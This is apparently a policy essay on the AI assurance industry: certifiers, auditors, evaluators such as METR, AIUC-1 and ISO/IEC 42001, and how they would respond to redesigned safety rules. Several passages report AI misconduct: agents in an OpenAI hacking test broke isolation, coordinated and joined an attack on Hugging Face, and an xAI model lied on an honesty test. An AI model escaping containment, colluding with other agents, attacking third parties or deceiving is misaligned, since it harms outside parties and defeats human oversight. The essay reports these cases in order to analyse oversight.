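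The customer base seems to have survived the transition. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for the two editions together, 35 percent more than in 2022. The exact growth rate doesn't mean much, because the survey's figures vary widely from year to year. Its count of certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, fell by a third in 2023 and then rose by about three quarters in 2024. The 2024 figures also predate the deadline, so they miss any companies that gave up certification at the last moment.

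Certifiers also pay when standards change. IAF gave them until 31 March 2026 to adopt a new edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard that governs how they audit information security. They had to adapt for the second time in about three years, and this time they could not as easily bill clients separately for the work. However, the new edition dropped a fixed minimum for auditors' work experience and training, which may make auditors cheaper to hire.

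This resembles the first row of the table. The old certificates lost all their value on a set date, but the auditors' skills stayed useful because someone who could check 114 controls could learn 11 new ones in a short course. The transition is good evidence that certifiers can tolerate a revision and make some money from it, but we can infer little from it about how they would respond if governments or customers stopped relying on certificates altogether.

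### Which trades gain from which changes

Consultancies probably gain the most when standards change. CertBetter's *ISO 27001 Certification Cost Australia 2026* puts the cost of moving to the new edition at A$19,000 to A$52,000, with the audit making up only about a quarter. The rest is gap analysis, new controls and technical work, much of which a company can buy from consultants. These figures are a vendor's estimate. The audit figure is so much higher than a day's fee that it probably includes an audit the company would have had anyway. If so, the certifier's share of the additional spending was even smaller. Consultants also adapt easily, because they can read a new rule and start advising on it without accreditation. The threat to them is a rule that covers far fewer companies, or one so simple that nobody needs advice.

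Certifiers depend more on repeat business under a particular scheme. They can handle regular updates if clients expect them, as with AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that is updated quarterly. A replacement scheme is a bigger risk to them, because they may have to win accreditation again while their clients consider other certifiers.

Software vendors can sell help with rule changes. *Europe’s Digital Omnibus*, an article by the vendor Lucinity, promotes shared controls that spare clients from "needing to rebuild systems each time a rule changes". The more often rules change, the more a subscription like this is worth. Large vendors have an advantage because they can spread the cost of each update over more customers. An update that costs 200,000 (another invented figure) works out at 2,000 per customer for a vendor with 100 customers, and 40 for a vendor with 5,000. But the software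 depends on rules that someone can turn into a list of controls, so a vendor might have little to update if a legislature replaced AI safety frameworks with liability for harm.

Whether evaluators profit from a redesign depends on who does the testing afterward. AI models improve so quickly that evaluators have to rebuild their tests every year or so regardless of legislation, and a new threshold may add little to that cost. Government testing could take away their clients, as in the third row, or make the government their largest client. The model fits nonprofit evaluators such as METR poorly, since profit is not their main aim.

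### Whether postponement is worse than change

Postponing a rule can hurt compliance trades more than revising it. In the ISO transition, certifiers kept earning fees from annual audits while they prepared for the new edition. A firm that has prepared for a rule with no predecessor has no such fees to rely on, and has to wait to be paid if the legislature delays the rule.

Suppose a certifier spends 150,000 preparing for a new rule that should bring it 100 clients, each at the same margin of 5,000 a year. A two-year delay costs it 1 million in margin over the five-year period, and no client pays a transition fee in the meantime. This outcome is worse than the new scheme in the table. The 150,000 is gone either way, though the training it paid for remains useful if the rule eventually arrives unchanged and the staff have not left. Delaying the revision of an existing standard would do much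 less harm, because the certifier would keep its clients and collect the transition fees later.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is a real example. It required thousands of companies to publish audited reports on their environmental and social effects. In April 2025 the EU postponed the first reports for many of them by two years, to 2028 and 2029 (Anthesis, *The EU Omnibus Package on Sustainability Disclosure*). In *ESG Reporting Postponed*, Quoracy complains that audit firms had spent two years on training, methods and tools because the EU had told them to prepare, and asks who will compensate them. Verdantix (2025), a research firm, had reported "panic" in the boardrooms of sustainability software, consulting and assurance providers when the proposal leaked that February.

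It is hard to say how much of the panic was about delay, because the EU also narrowed the directive to cover fewer companies. Audencia's *The Regulation Effect* describes this change in an article about consultants who had built careers on the directive. Consultants can still expect work from a company that will report two years late, but they may get none from a company that never has to report. In the model's terms, the reform combined a postponement with a partial abolition, and the abolition may well have cost consultants more.

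Despite the losses, not all of the profession opposed the reform. According to its *Q&A*, the accountancy body ACCA supported the aims of the sustainability omnibus but asked for reporting rules that worked well alongside international standards. Its moderation may reflect the fact that many accountants work for the companies that have to write the reports. Opposition from auditors might not have changed much, since Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, found that large companies and those linked to American interests were over-represented in the closed-door consultations behind the reform.

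Postponement matters for AI because redesigning rules often delays them. The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI has already left firms that prepared early waiting for clients. If California repealed SB 53 and took two years to set up a licensing system, evaluators and auditors could lose income during the gap, even if licensing would eventually bring them more work. They would have a reason to defend SB 53 even with no attachment to its design. The state could remove much of that reason by keeping SB 53 in force until the licensing authority was ready.

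## The case that developers and governments decide, whatever auditors want

Auditors, evaluators and certifiers may care a great deal about how a safety framework is redesigned and still have no effect on it. They cannot check a frontier developer thoroughly without its cooperation, many of them also need its money, and they disagree about what to check. If these weaknesses are decisive, the preferences of these groups hardly matter, and safety frameworks will last as long as developers and governments find them useful.

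Developers changed their frameworks repeatedly in 2026, so it is possible to look at whether anyone who checks them got in the way.

### Developers rewrote their frameworks for their own reasons

The clearest case is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise had covered deployment as well as development. Semafor described the old rule as a binary trigger and its replacement, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as a set of more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead.

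Gallagher reports another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said that policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

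Both reasons concern Anthropic's own position, not what auditors wanted. The change was also closer to a redesign than a revision, since a threshold matters much less if crossing it no longer requires the company to stop. Anthropic then issued four more versions by 8 July, about one every five weeks.

When an accident prompted OpenAI to make changes, it decided just as independently what they would be. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company called its safety rules outdated and began to rewrite them, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal hacking test. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

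A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and not follow it. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Whether an evaluator could have resisted

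METR had more of its reputation invested in the original design than most evaluators, and so had more reason to defend it. METR says it prototyped the approach of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, which many developers then adopted. In September 2023 it published a post explaining why it found such policies promising.

There is little sign that METR fought for the pause promise. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no statement about Anthropic's decision, but the list leaves out some of METR's major reports, and the staff may have objected elsewhere or in private. In any case, they had no vote on the policy. They could have criticised Anthropic publicly or refused to work with it, but if they had refused, METR would have lost its access and Anthropic could have invited someone else.

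METR may also have been less attached to the template than its history suggests. In January 2025 it argued publicly that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, although such testing is a large part of what most frameworks promise. A year later it piloted an assessment of whole companies, designed to be repeated at regular intervals regardless of when models were released. An organisation trying to protect its investment in pre-release threshold tests would be very unlikely to do this. METR's record also counts against the claim that evaluators hold the existing design in place, at least for a nonprofit whose donors don't expect it to sell tests.

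METR has challenged how Anthropic applied its policy. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

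So an evaluator can contradict a developer in public and keep working with it. The February revision may have made this easier. If Karnofsky is right about the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have put an enormous amount of money at risk, so Anthropic would have had a stronger motive to dispute the finding.

All of these cases concern policies that companies wrote for themselves, which limits what they show about the laws. Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, and OpenAI now does too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match California's law and the EU Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also explains that the company will go on developing its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently.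 A developer can therefore rewrite its working policy every month while the document that an auditor would check against the law stays the same. Evaluators couldn't stop companies from changing their working policies, but this is weak evidence of how hard it would be for a legislature to change the template in the statutes.

### Governments can create or remove the work

Governments decide whether that template stays in law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them. If Congress had agreed, the state requirements for outside checks could have ended before most evaluators had earned anything from that work.

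By October the evaluators' prospects looked much better. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It had already promised stronger outside assessment in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies to verify that it did. Within seven months, an administration and a few executives had threatened the evaluators' future work and then greatly expanded it.

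METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents. His testimony came after Amodei's proposal, so it cannot have caused the proposal. It is also a poor test of evaluators' influence, because Painter was asking for more scrutiny when the industry's leaders were offering it.

### Evaluators work on the developers' terms

METR's investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI shows how an evaluator depends on the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to message each other, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done.

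METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine and excluded earlier incidents during training, the compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. METR reports that the official window opened on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let it publish thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

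The best-known fact about the investigation is that OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of model usage, which Stan (2026) highlighted in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR's own account includes the same figure as an estimate. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free credits for running models.

METR probably depends on OpenAI for access to data rather than for that sum. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it could have bought the credits for less than 1 percent of that. Only OpenAI could provide the 1,300 or so transcripts of the agents' work. Free usage may matter more over a whole year, since METR also relies on it for research and engineering and describes the amount as significant. It would also matter more to a small auditing firm without donors.

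METR is unusually open about how its need for access affects its reports. In a footnote, it explains that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns influenced what they wrote and redacted, although METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also made some concessions after METR complained about gaps in the data, inviting the researchers back twice and giving them a fuller set of transcripts.

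The pilot in February and March had similar limits. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw without anyone announcing it until they approved the release of their non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. But the companies did not have the right to approve the final report, which some earlier agreements had given them.

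METR got more access to Anthropic that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, again without payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

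METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a sensible worry if one thinks the industry is already moving too fast. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

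These arrangements let an evaluator embarrass a developer, as METR has done, but give it much less power to restrict what the developer does. An evaluator that tones down a report to protect its access would presumably also hesitate to campaign against the same companies over a bill.

### Auditors disagree about what to audit

An industry has to agree on what it is defending before it can block a reform, and AI auditors don't yet agree on what a good audit involves. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed several of them about Amodei's proposal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also wanted an audit team to match the development team role for role, but worried that auditors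 working in a developer's offices would make friends there and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Specialists also disagree about methods. Chiodo wants to observe models when they have no reason to think anyone is testing them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, found that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Even so, Steinhardt was not convinced that people should evaluate random samples of a model's conversations, since this would not reveal new problems before they happen.

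Accountants and security certifiers would probably add further disagreements, because each trade has reason to recommend the checks it already knows how to do. Suppose a law made a developer spend $10 million a year on outside checks. If the law required checks on whether the company had followed its own procedures, accounting firms and consultancies would be well placed to get most of the money. Security certifiers would do better if it focused on protecting model weights from theft, and evaluators would do better if it required tests of what a model can do. A legislator who heard from all three might get three different recommendations, each from a credible expert, and could pick whichever suited the bill.

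Developers can also take advantage of this variety. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. If one of them asks for too much, Anthropic can give more of the work to another.

Accenture's involvement makes it harder to describe the evaluators as small. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI from inside the companies that develop it. Spread evenly, Accenture's share would be at least $200 million a year. But no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so Accenture isn't investing in a settled set of rules. Its staff could keep most of their value under a new law that dropped capability thresholds,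 as long as the law still placed evaluators inside AI developers. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may not want a public fight with a leading AI supplier.

These rival trades would all lose if a legislature stopped requiring or encouraging outside checks and relied on lawsuits after an accident, and they could easily unite against that. They would find it much harder to unite against a redesign that moved work from one trade to another, because some of them would gain. Their disagreements therefore weaken any defence of the current template more than they weaken the defence of auditing in general.

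### How a weak trade could still entrench a template

Developers have good reason to like a template that grew out of their own policies, and auditors may help to keep it in place because they depend on developers for work. An auditor in that position has little reason to tell a legislature that the template is poorly designed. Every favourable audit would also make the template look more tested than it is, even if the auditor had checked the company only against its own undemanding promises. In this case, developers would be the main cause of entrenchment, but auditors would make their position easier to defend.

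Developers may soon have more influence over what auditors check. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI said it would work with other leading developers on standards for frontier AI, "with or without government support". Auditors could then become experts in a standard written by the companies they audit. If those companies later opposed a redesign, auditors would have reason to oppose it too, both to protect the value of their expertise and to keep their clients' approval.

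The record so far is mixed. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's report in May, and by August Anthropic had given METR deeper access, so the company was not simply choosing evaluators who agreed with it. Anthropic also says evaluators need to be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose to allow this criticism, and could choose differently when a finding threatens an important product.

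A legal requirement would change the relationship between developers and assessors. During METR's pilot, a company could have withdrawn without outsiders knowing. A law like Illinois's requires a developer to find an assessor. SB 813, which California's legislature passed in August 2026, provides for the state to certify independent verifiers by 2028. A developer could then dismiss one verifier but would have to find another.

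The power this gives verifiers depends on how many there are. A developer can replace a difficult verifier within weeks if the state certifies twenty capable firms, but if it certifies only two, each can insist on better access and expect officials to listen when it comments on a bill. Krywko reports that qualified people are hard to find, which makes the smaller number more likely, at least in the first years. The shortage would also make individual experts less afraid of a redesign, since they could expect to find work under the new rules, but a firm that had paid for certification might still want to keep its advantage.

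The weakness of evaluators in 2026 is poor evidence of how they will behave in 2030, because they may organise only after a law has given them something to defend, as the Civil War veterans did. Most of the laws that could do this are very new or not yet in effect.

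## How large the AI assurance market is and who is in it

Many people already check AI systems for a living, even though the law mostly doesn't require anyone to hire them. In 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country. They employed 12,572 people, about 24 per firm, and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is the value of a firm's output minus what it pays other firms for goods and services.

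### What the British study counted

Only 84 of these firms specialised in AI assurance. The trade association techUK (2024) lists the others as 182 diversified firms, 225 AI developers and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The developers and adopters make up almost half of the total, and excluding them leaves 266 firms. They have to obey AI rules as well as earn money from them, so a redesign of the rules would affect them differently from auditors.

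Although few in number, the specialists produced about £360 million of the GVA, according to BCS, the British professional body for IT. That is an average of £4.3 million each, compared with £1.5 million for firms in the other groups. If their output per worker was typical, they employed around 4,500 people.

The number of specialists also seems to have grown quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that an official study in 2023 had found only 17. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, since the counts come from different studies. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, another official study, found 66 British firms working in the narrower field of AI security.

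The UK government had a reason to look hard for these firms. It commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the market, identify what was holding it back and suggest policies to help it grow, according to *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. A government that wants an assurance industry may oppose proposals to shrink it.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* later repeated the 2024 figures without a new count. Those figures exclude everything that accountancy firms and insurers have launched since the 2024 count, and the market is almost certainly larger now.

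### Why forecasts of the market differ so much

The government has also published two forecasts, one nearly three times the other. The 2024 study suggested that the industry's GVA could pass £6.5 billion within a decade, and the roadmap put it at £18.8 billion by 2035. Both start from £1.01 billion, so the first implies growth of about 20 percent a year and the second about 30 percent. One year of data on a new industry is not enough to show which rate to expect. Both forecasts also assume that the barriers to growth are removed.

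The size of a market also depends on whether it is measured by revenue or by gross value added (GVA). The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the whole British AI sector's revenue at £23.9 billion and its GVA at £11.8 billion, about half as much.

Companies that sell market forecasts face all of these problems, and they also have to decide what belongs in the market. One might count only audits and certificates, while another might also include software, consulting and the wages of companies' own compliance staff. Suppose the first starts from $1 billion and assumes growth of 20 percent a year, and the second starts from $3 billion and assumes 35 percent. After ten years their forecasts are about $6 billion and $60 billion, solely because they chose different starting figures and growth rates.

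Even an accurate forecast would be weak evidence about entrenchment, because suppliers defend income they already have or have invested to get, and a forecast for 2035 is mostly about firms and clients that don't exist yet.

### Who sells assurance

The biggest companies in the market are accountancy firms, and AI is a small part of their business. PwC launched a service called Assurance for AI in June 2025 (PwC, 2025). It promised clients confidence that their AI was responsible and transparent and, "in a growing number of situations", in line with what regulators expect, so regulation was evidently only one of the reasons PwC thought clients would buy. KPMG announced its own service that September. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* describes it as a way for boards and audit committees to understand how their companies govern AI.

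The size of these firms is a poor measure of their stake in AI rules. KPMG could close its AI assurance practice and remain one of the Big Four, the accountancy networks that audit most large companies. But the Big Four would bring existing influence to a political fight, since they already deal with legislators and regulators about financial audits.

Security certifiers are smaller and more exposed, but they spread their risk across many schemes. Schellman (2026) describes itself as one of the fifty largest accountancy firms in America. It audits companies against rules for payment cards, health data and government cloud services, and it was the first certifier that America's national accreditation body approved for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, which won the same approval the following year, and BSI offer a similar range of audits. If one of these schemes disappeared, such a firm would lose some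 income and move its auditors to the others.

Evaluators of frontier models are a much smaller group, and several of the best known are nonprofits. METR's $71 million in commitments came from donors, not from the developers it assesses. The commercial market for deep assessments is still small. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI relied on public information and publicly available products, and that developers who allowed more access usually negotiated a custom contract each time.

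The newest entrants are insurers and start-ups, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is both. It raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Its standard, AIUC-1, has quickly attracted certifiers, one of the Big Four accounting firms and the American accountancy profession.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing code or issuing refunds. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that agents' actions can be hard to reverse, that people often don't review them first, and that agents' behaviour can change with the tools and data they receive. A yearly check of a company's documents would miss much of this.

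Former Anthropic staff founded AIUC. It developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the American government. A consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders also took part. Such leaders decide whether a large company buys an AI product, so buyers had a say in the standard from the beginning.

The standard has six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. It draws on older frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework, so auditors who know those can reuse much of what they know.

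To get a certificate, a company hires an auditor that AIUC has authorised. Schellman, which became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, collects evidence about the company's controls and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests, which put the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. It then decides whether to issue the certificate, and repeats the tests every quarter. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint, estimates that certification takes five to ten weeks.

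KPMG is a customer of AI assurance as well as a seller. In August it put one of its own products through this process. KPMG (2026) reports that more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Some of the tests checked whether the agent made things up or obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The coding companies Lovable and Cursor also hold certificates, according to CFO Dive.

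Since June, buyers have been able to look up certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) public registry. The Alliance helped write the standard, so it is promoting its own work, but the registry also makes the certificate more useful as more companies join. Such growth in usefulness is one of Brian Arthur's conditions for an early lead to reinforce itself.

#### One company in several roles

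AIUC writes the standard for AI agents, accredits the auditors and tests the agents, though outside auditors collect part of the evidence. In the European system for toys, separate bodies do those three jobs. AIUC also sells the insurance. However, a firm that audits a client against AIUC-1 may not also prepare that client for the audit, according to a consultancy's listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to the same listing, there was one accredited auditor in February. Sensiba has since gained provisional accreditation.

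AIUC owns the AIUC-1 standard, so if it decided that the basic design was wrong, it could replace the standard without the agreement of a legislature or an international committee. It already updates AIUC-1 every quarter to reflect new research, incidents and AI capabilities. Schellman could object or leave, but it has several other schemes to sell and may not think the argument worthwhile.

This arrangement suits firms that profit from frequent changes to the standard, and it gives auditors little reason to build an expensive practice around one edition. It may suit clients less well, since a bank that has written AIUC-1 into hundreds of supplier contracts might be the first to complain if the certificate changed meaning.

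#### What insurance changes

AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, argues that an insurer that has to price the risk of data leaks and made-up answers will discipline companies faster than a framework document can. The reasoning is that an auditor gets the same fee whether or not the agent later causes harm, while an insurer has to pay for covered losses. An insurer that found that a test didn't predict claims would have good reason to drop it, even if auditors liked it.

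That would work against entrenchment, but only once there are enough claims to learn from. It also works poorly for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, an accident that causes $1 billion of damage (California's legal threshold for a catastrophic risk) costs the insurer no more than one that causes $50 million. The insurer would want to prevent both, but it has no financial reason to spend extra on preventing the larger one. Insurance can therefore improve tests for everyday failures without doing much about the risks in a frontier safety framework.

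### Why the accountants joined

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American certified public accountants, announced a joint product with AIUC. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes the product as an assurance certification in its pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

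A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over its information systems. A company that runs payroll for other businesses, for example, holds their employees' bank details. It can't let every client inspect its servers, so it pays an accountant to examine its controls and shows the report to anyone who asks. The report might confirm that only authorised staff can open the payroll files. It would not normally show whether an AI agent with access to those files could be tricked into emailing them to a stranger, which is the kind of thing AIUC tests.

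Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AICPA and AIUC call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. PwC had called its own service the first of its kind sixteen months earlier. These claims mainly show that several firms are competing to define a new product.

The partnership addresses a problem that accountants had identified themselves. An accountant can only give an opinion by comparing something with suitable criteria, and for AI these were largely missing. Two honest accountants may disagree about whether a company's hiring software is fair because they mean different things by "fair". A joint study by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, which Accounting Today covered in *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, named this gap as one of the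 main obstacles to AI assurance. Another was that AI systems keep changing, so evidence from March may be out of date by June. AIUC-1 offers a list of criteria to fill the gap and quarterly tests to keep the evidence current.

The same study allowed the company being examined to choose the criteria if no suitable ones existed. A company could then pick an easy standard and receive a genuine report from an accountant for meeting it, much as a developer under SB 53 can write its own undemanding framework. A common standard such as AIUC-1 would make this harder, provided customers insist on it.

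Joining AIUC-1 to SOC 2 also gives accountants an advantage over their rivals. Only CPA firms may issue SOC 2 reports, so a start-up could test an agent but couldn't sign the accountant's part of the combined product. This is a barrier to entry. According to the earlier joint study, technology consultancies and internal audit teams sell services they call assurance but don't necessarily follow the accounting profession's standards. This warning about quality may be fair, but it comes from a profession with an interest in criticising its competitors.

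The accountants have been open about wanting to influence the rules. The study urged CPAs to play "an active role in shaping the criteria and assurance requirements for AI". An AICPA manager told the Journal of Accountancy that CPAs were well placed to do this work because of their credibility and skills. In December, the AICPA and CIMA, a body for management accountants, appointed an executive to lead "AI alignment and coordination" (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*). This is clearer evidence of trying to shape the rules than anything the frontier evaluators have produced, but the accountants want a role in AI assurance and have shown no particular attachment to capability thresholds.

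Accountants also haven't invested much money in any one design yet. In 2025 many CPA firms were "still exploring AI assurance as a service", according to a statement from CPA Canada in Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*. The joint product is a pilot, and its SOC 2 half is about to change. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. That consultation lasts about eleven weeks, nearly as long as AIUC's full revision cycle, so the partners may struggle to keep the two halves synchronized. A redesign in 2027 would therefore cost accountants very little, but it could cost more by 2032, when thousands of them could be trained in the combined product.

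### How little depends on the frontier template

Almost everything described so far is enterprise work. The typical customer is a company that sells an AI product to other companies and buys certificates to reassure them. It would keep buying them even if California repealed SB 53. AIUC-1 has a few controls on catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint, but these are a small part of the standard.

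Nobody has published a count of the people whose work depends on frontier safety frameworks, so any figure is a guess. If fifteen developers fall under frontier rules somewhere in the world, and each uses 10 to 50 outsiders full-time for tests, audits and legal advice, the total is 150 to 750 people. Even 10 looks high for most developers, given that METR's long assessment of Anthropic took only about half a person-year.

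The size of the global assurance workforce is also unknown. Britain's was about 12,600 in 2024. Four times that, or about 50,000, is probably too low an estimate for the world, because the American economy alone is around eight times the size of Britain's. Much of the evaluators' work would still be needed after a redesign, but perhaps a third of it, such as checking a developer's conduct against its own thresholds, would lose its purpose if the template were dropped.

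| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders working full-time on frontier developers | 150 | 750 |
| Share of 50,000 assurance workers | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Share whose work depends on the template | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The result could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but even five times the high guess would be only 2.5 percent.

Frontier work could grow fast. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year, Accenture's planned investment of at least $200 million a year could pay for 800 evaluators, more than the high guess for the whole field. But few of them would depend on the template, because they would be embedded evaluators.

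Mancur Olson's argument about small groups is a reason not to dismiss a few hundred people. They would still need allies, and AIUC might provide some. Two of its staff, including co-founder Rajiv Dattani, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others. The paper recommends that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. It also proposes a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

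If governments adopted these proposals, insurers would need a way to assess frontier developers, and a version of AIUC-1 would be an obvious candidate. Schellman, KPMG and the CPAs trained in the combined product could then earn money from frontier rules as well as enterprise work, so they would have a reason to care how those rules were designed.

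## ISO/IEC 42001 and the chain of bodies that certify it

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has the most developed system behind it of any certificate an AI company can buy. Standards bodies, accreditors, certifiers and trainers have all spent money on it. Of all the organisations in AI assurance, these are the most likely to have made investments that would lose their value under a different rule.

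### What the standard requires

ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published the standard in December 2023. It covers the AI management system, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* defines as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI and the processes for achieving them. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge.

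In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who both work for the certifier Schellman, explain how this works. A company first decides whether it uses, provides or develops AI, and which of its products or processes it wants to certify. It assesses how those systems could affect people and the business, and records the risks in a register. Then it chooses controls from the standard's Annex A and justifies its choice in a statement of applicability.

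Suppose a recruitment firm uses software that ranks job applicants. Its impact assessment might find that the software could disadvantage older applicants. The firm would add this to its register, choose a control, such as comparing rankings by age group every three months, and make a named manager responsible. An auditor would check that the manager exists, that the comparisons took place and that someone acted on the results.

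The certificate covers this management system, not the quality of the software. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, holds a certificate for using AI in software development, consulting and its internal processes. Like every such certificate, it has to include a statement that the company may not use it to label products.

### What the standard leaves out

ANSI's outline of the standard covers risk and impact assessment, data, security and controls, but includes no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This is unsurprising because the standard has to suit law firms and advertising agencies as well as AI developers, and a threshold for help with biological weapons would be irrelevant to most of them.

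Release decisions are a less clear case. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications, says auditors trace each model release to approvals, test results and a signature. If that is right, an auditor could object when a developer released a model without the approval its own procedure required, but could not object that the test results were too alarming unless they breached a limit the developer had set for itself.

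The auditors' instructions support the same conclusion. India's accreditation body, NABCB, assesses certifiers with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces the international rules for AI audits. In the main audit, auditors must check that the management system works and that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The rules let auditors compare controls beyond the standard's own list, so a developer could write capability thresholds into its policies and have a certifier check them. But it could also choose vaguer policies and have those checked instead, which is much the same as Gallagher's complaint about SB 53.

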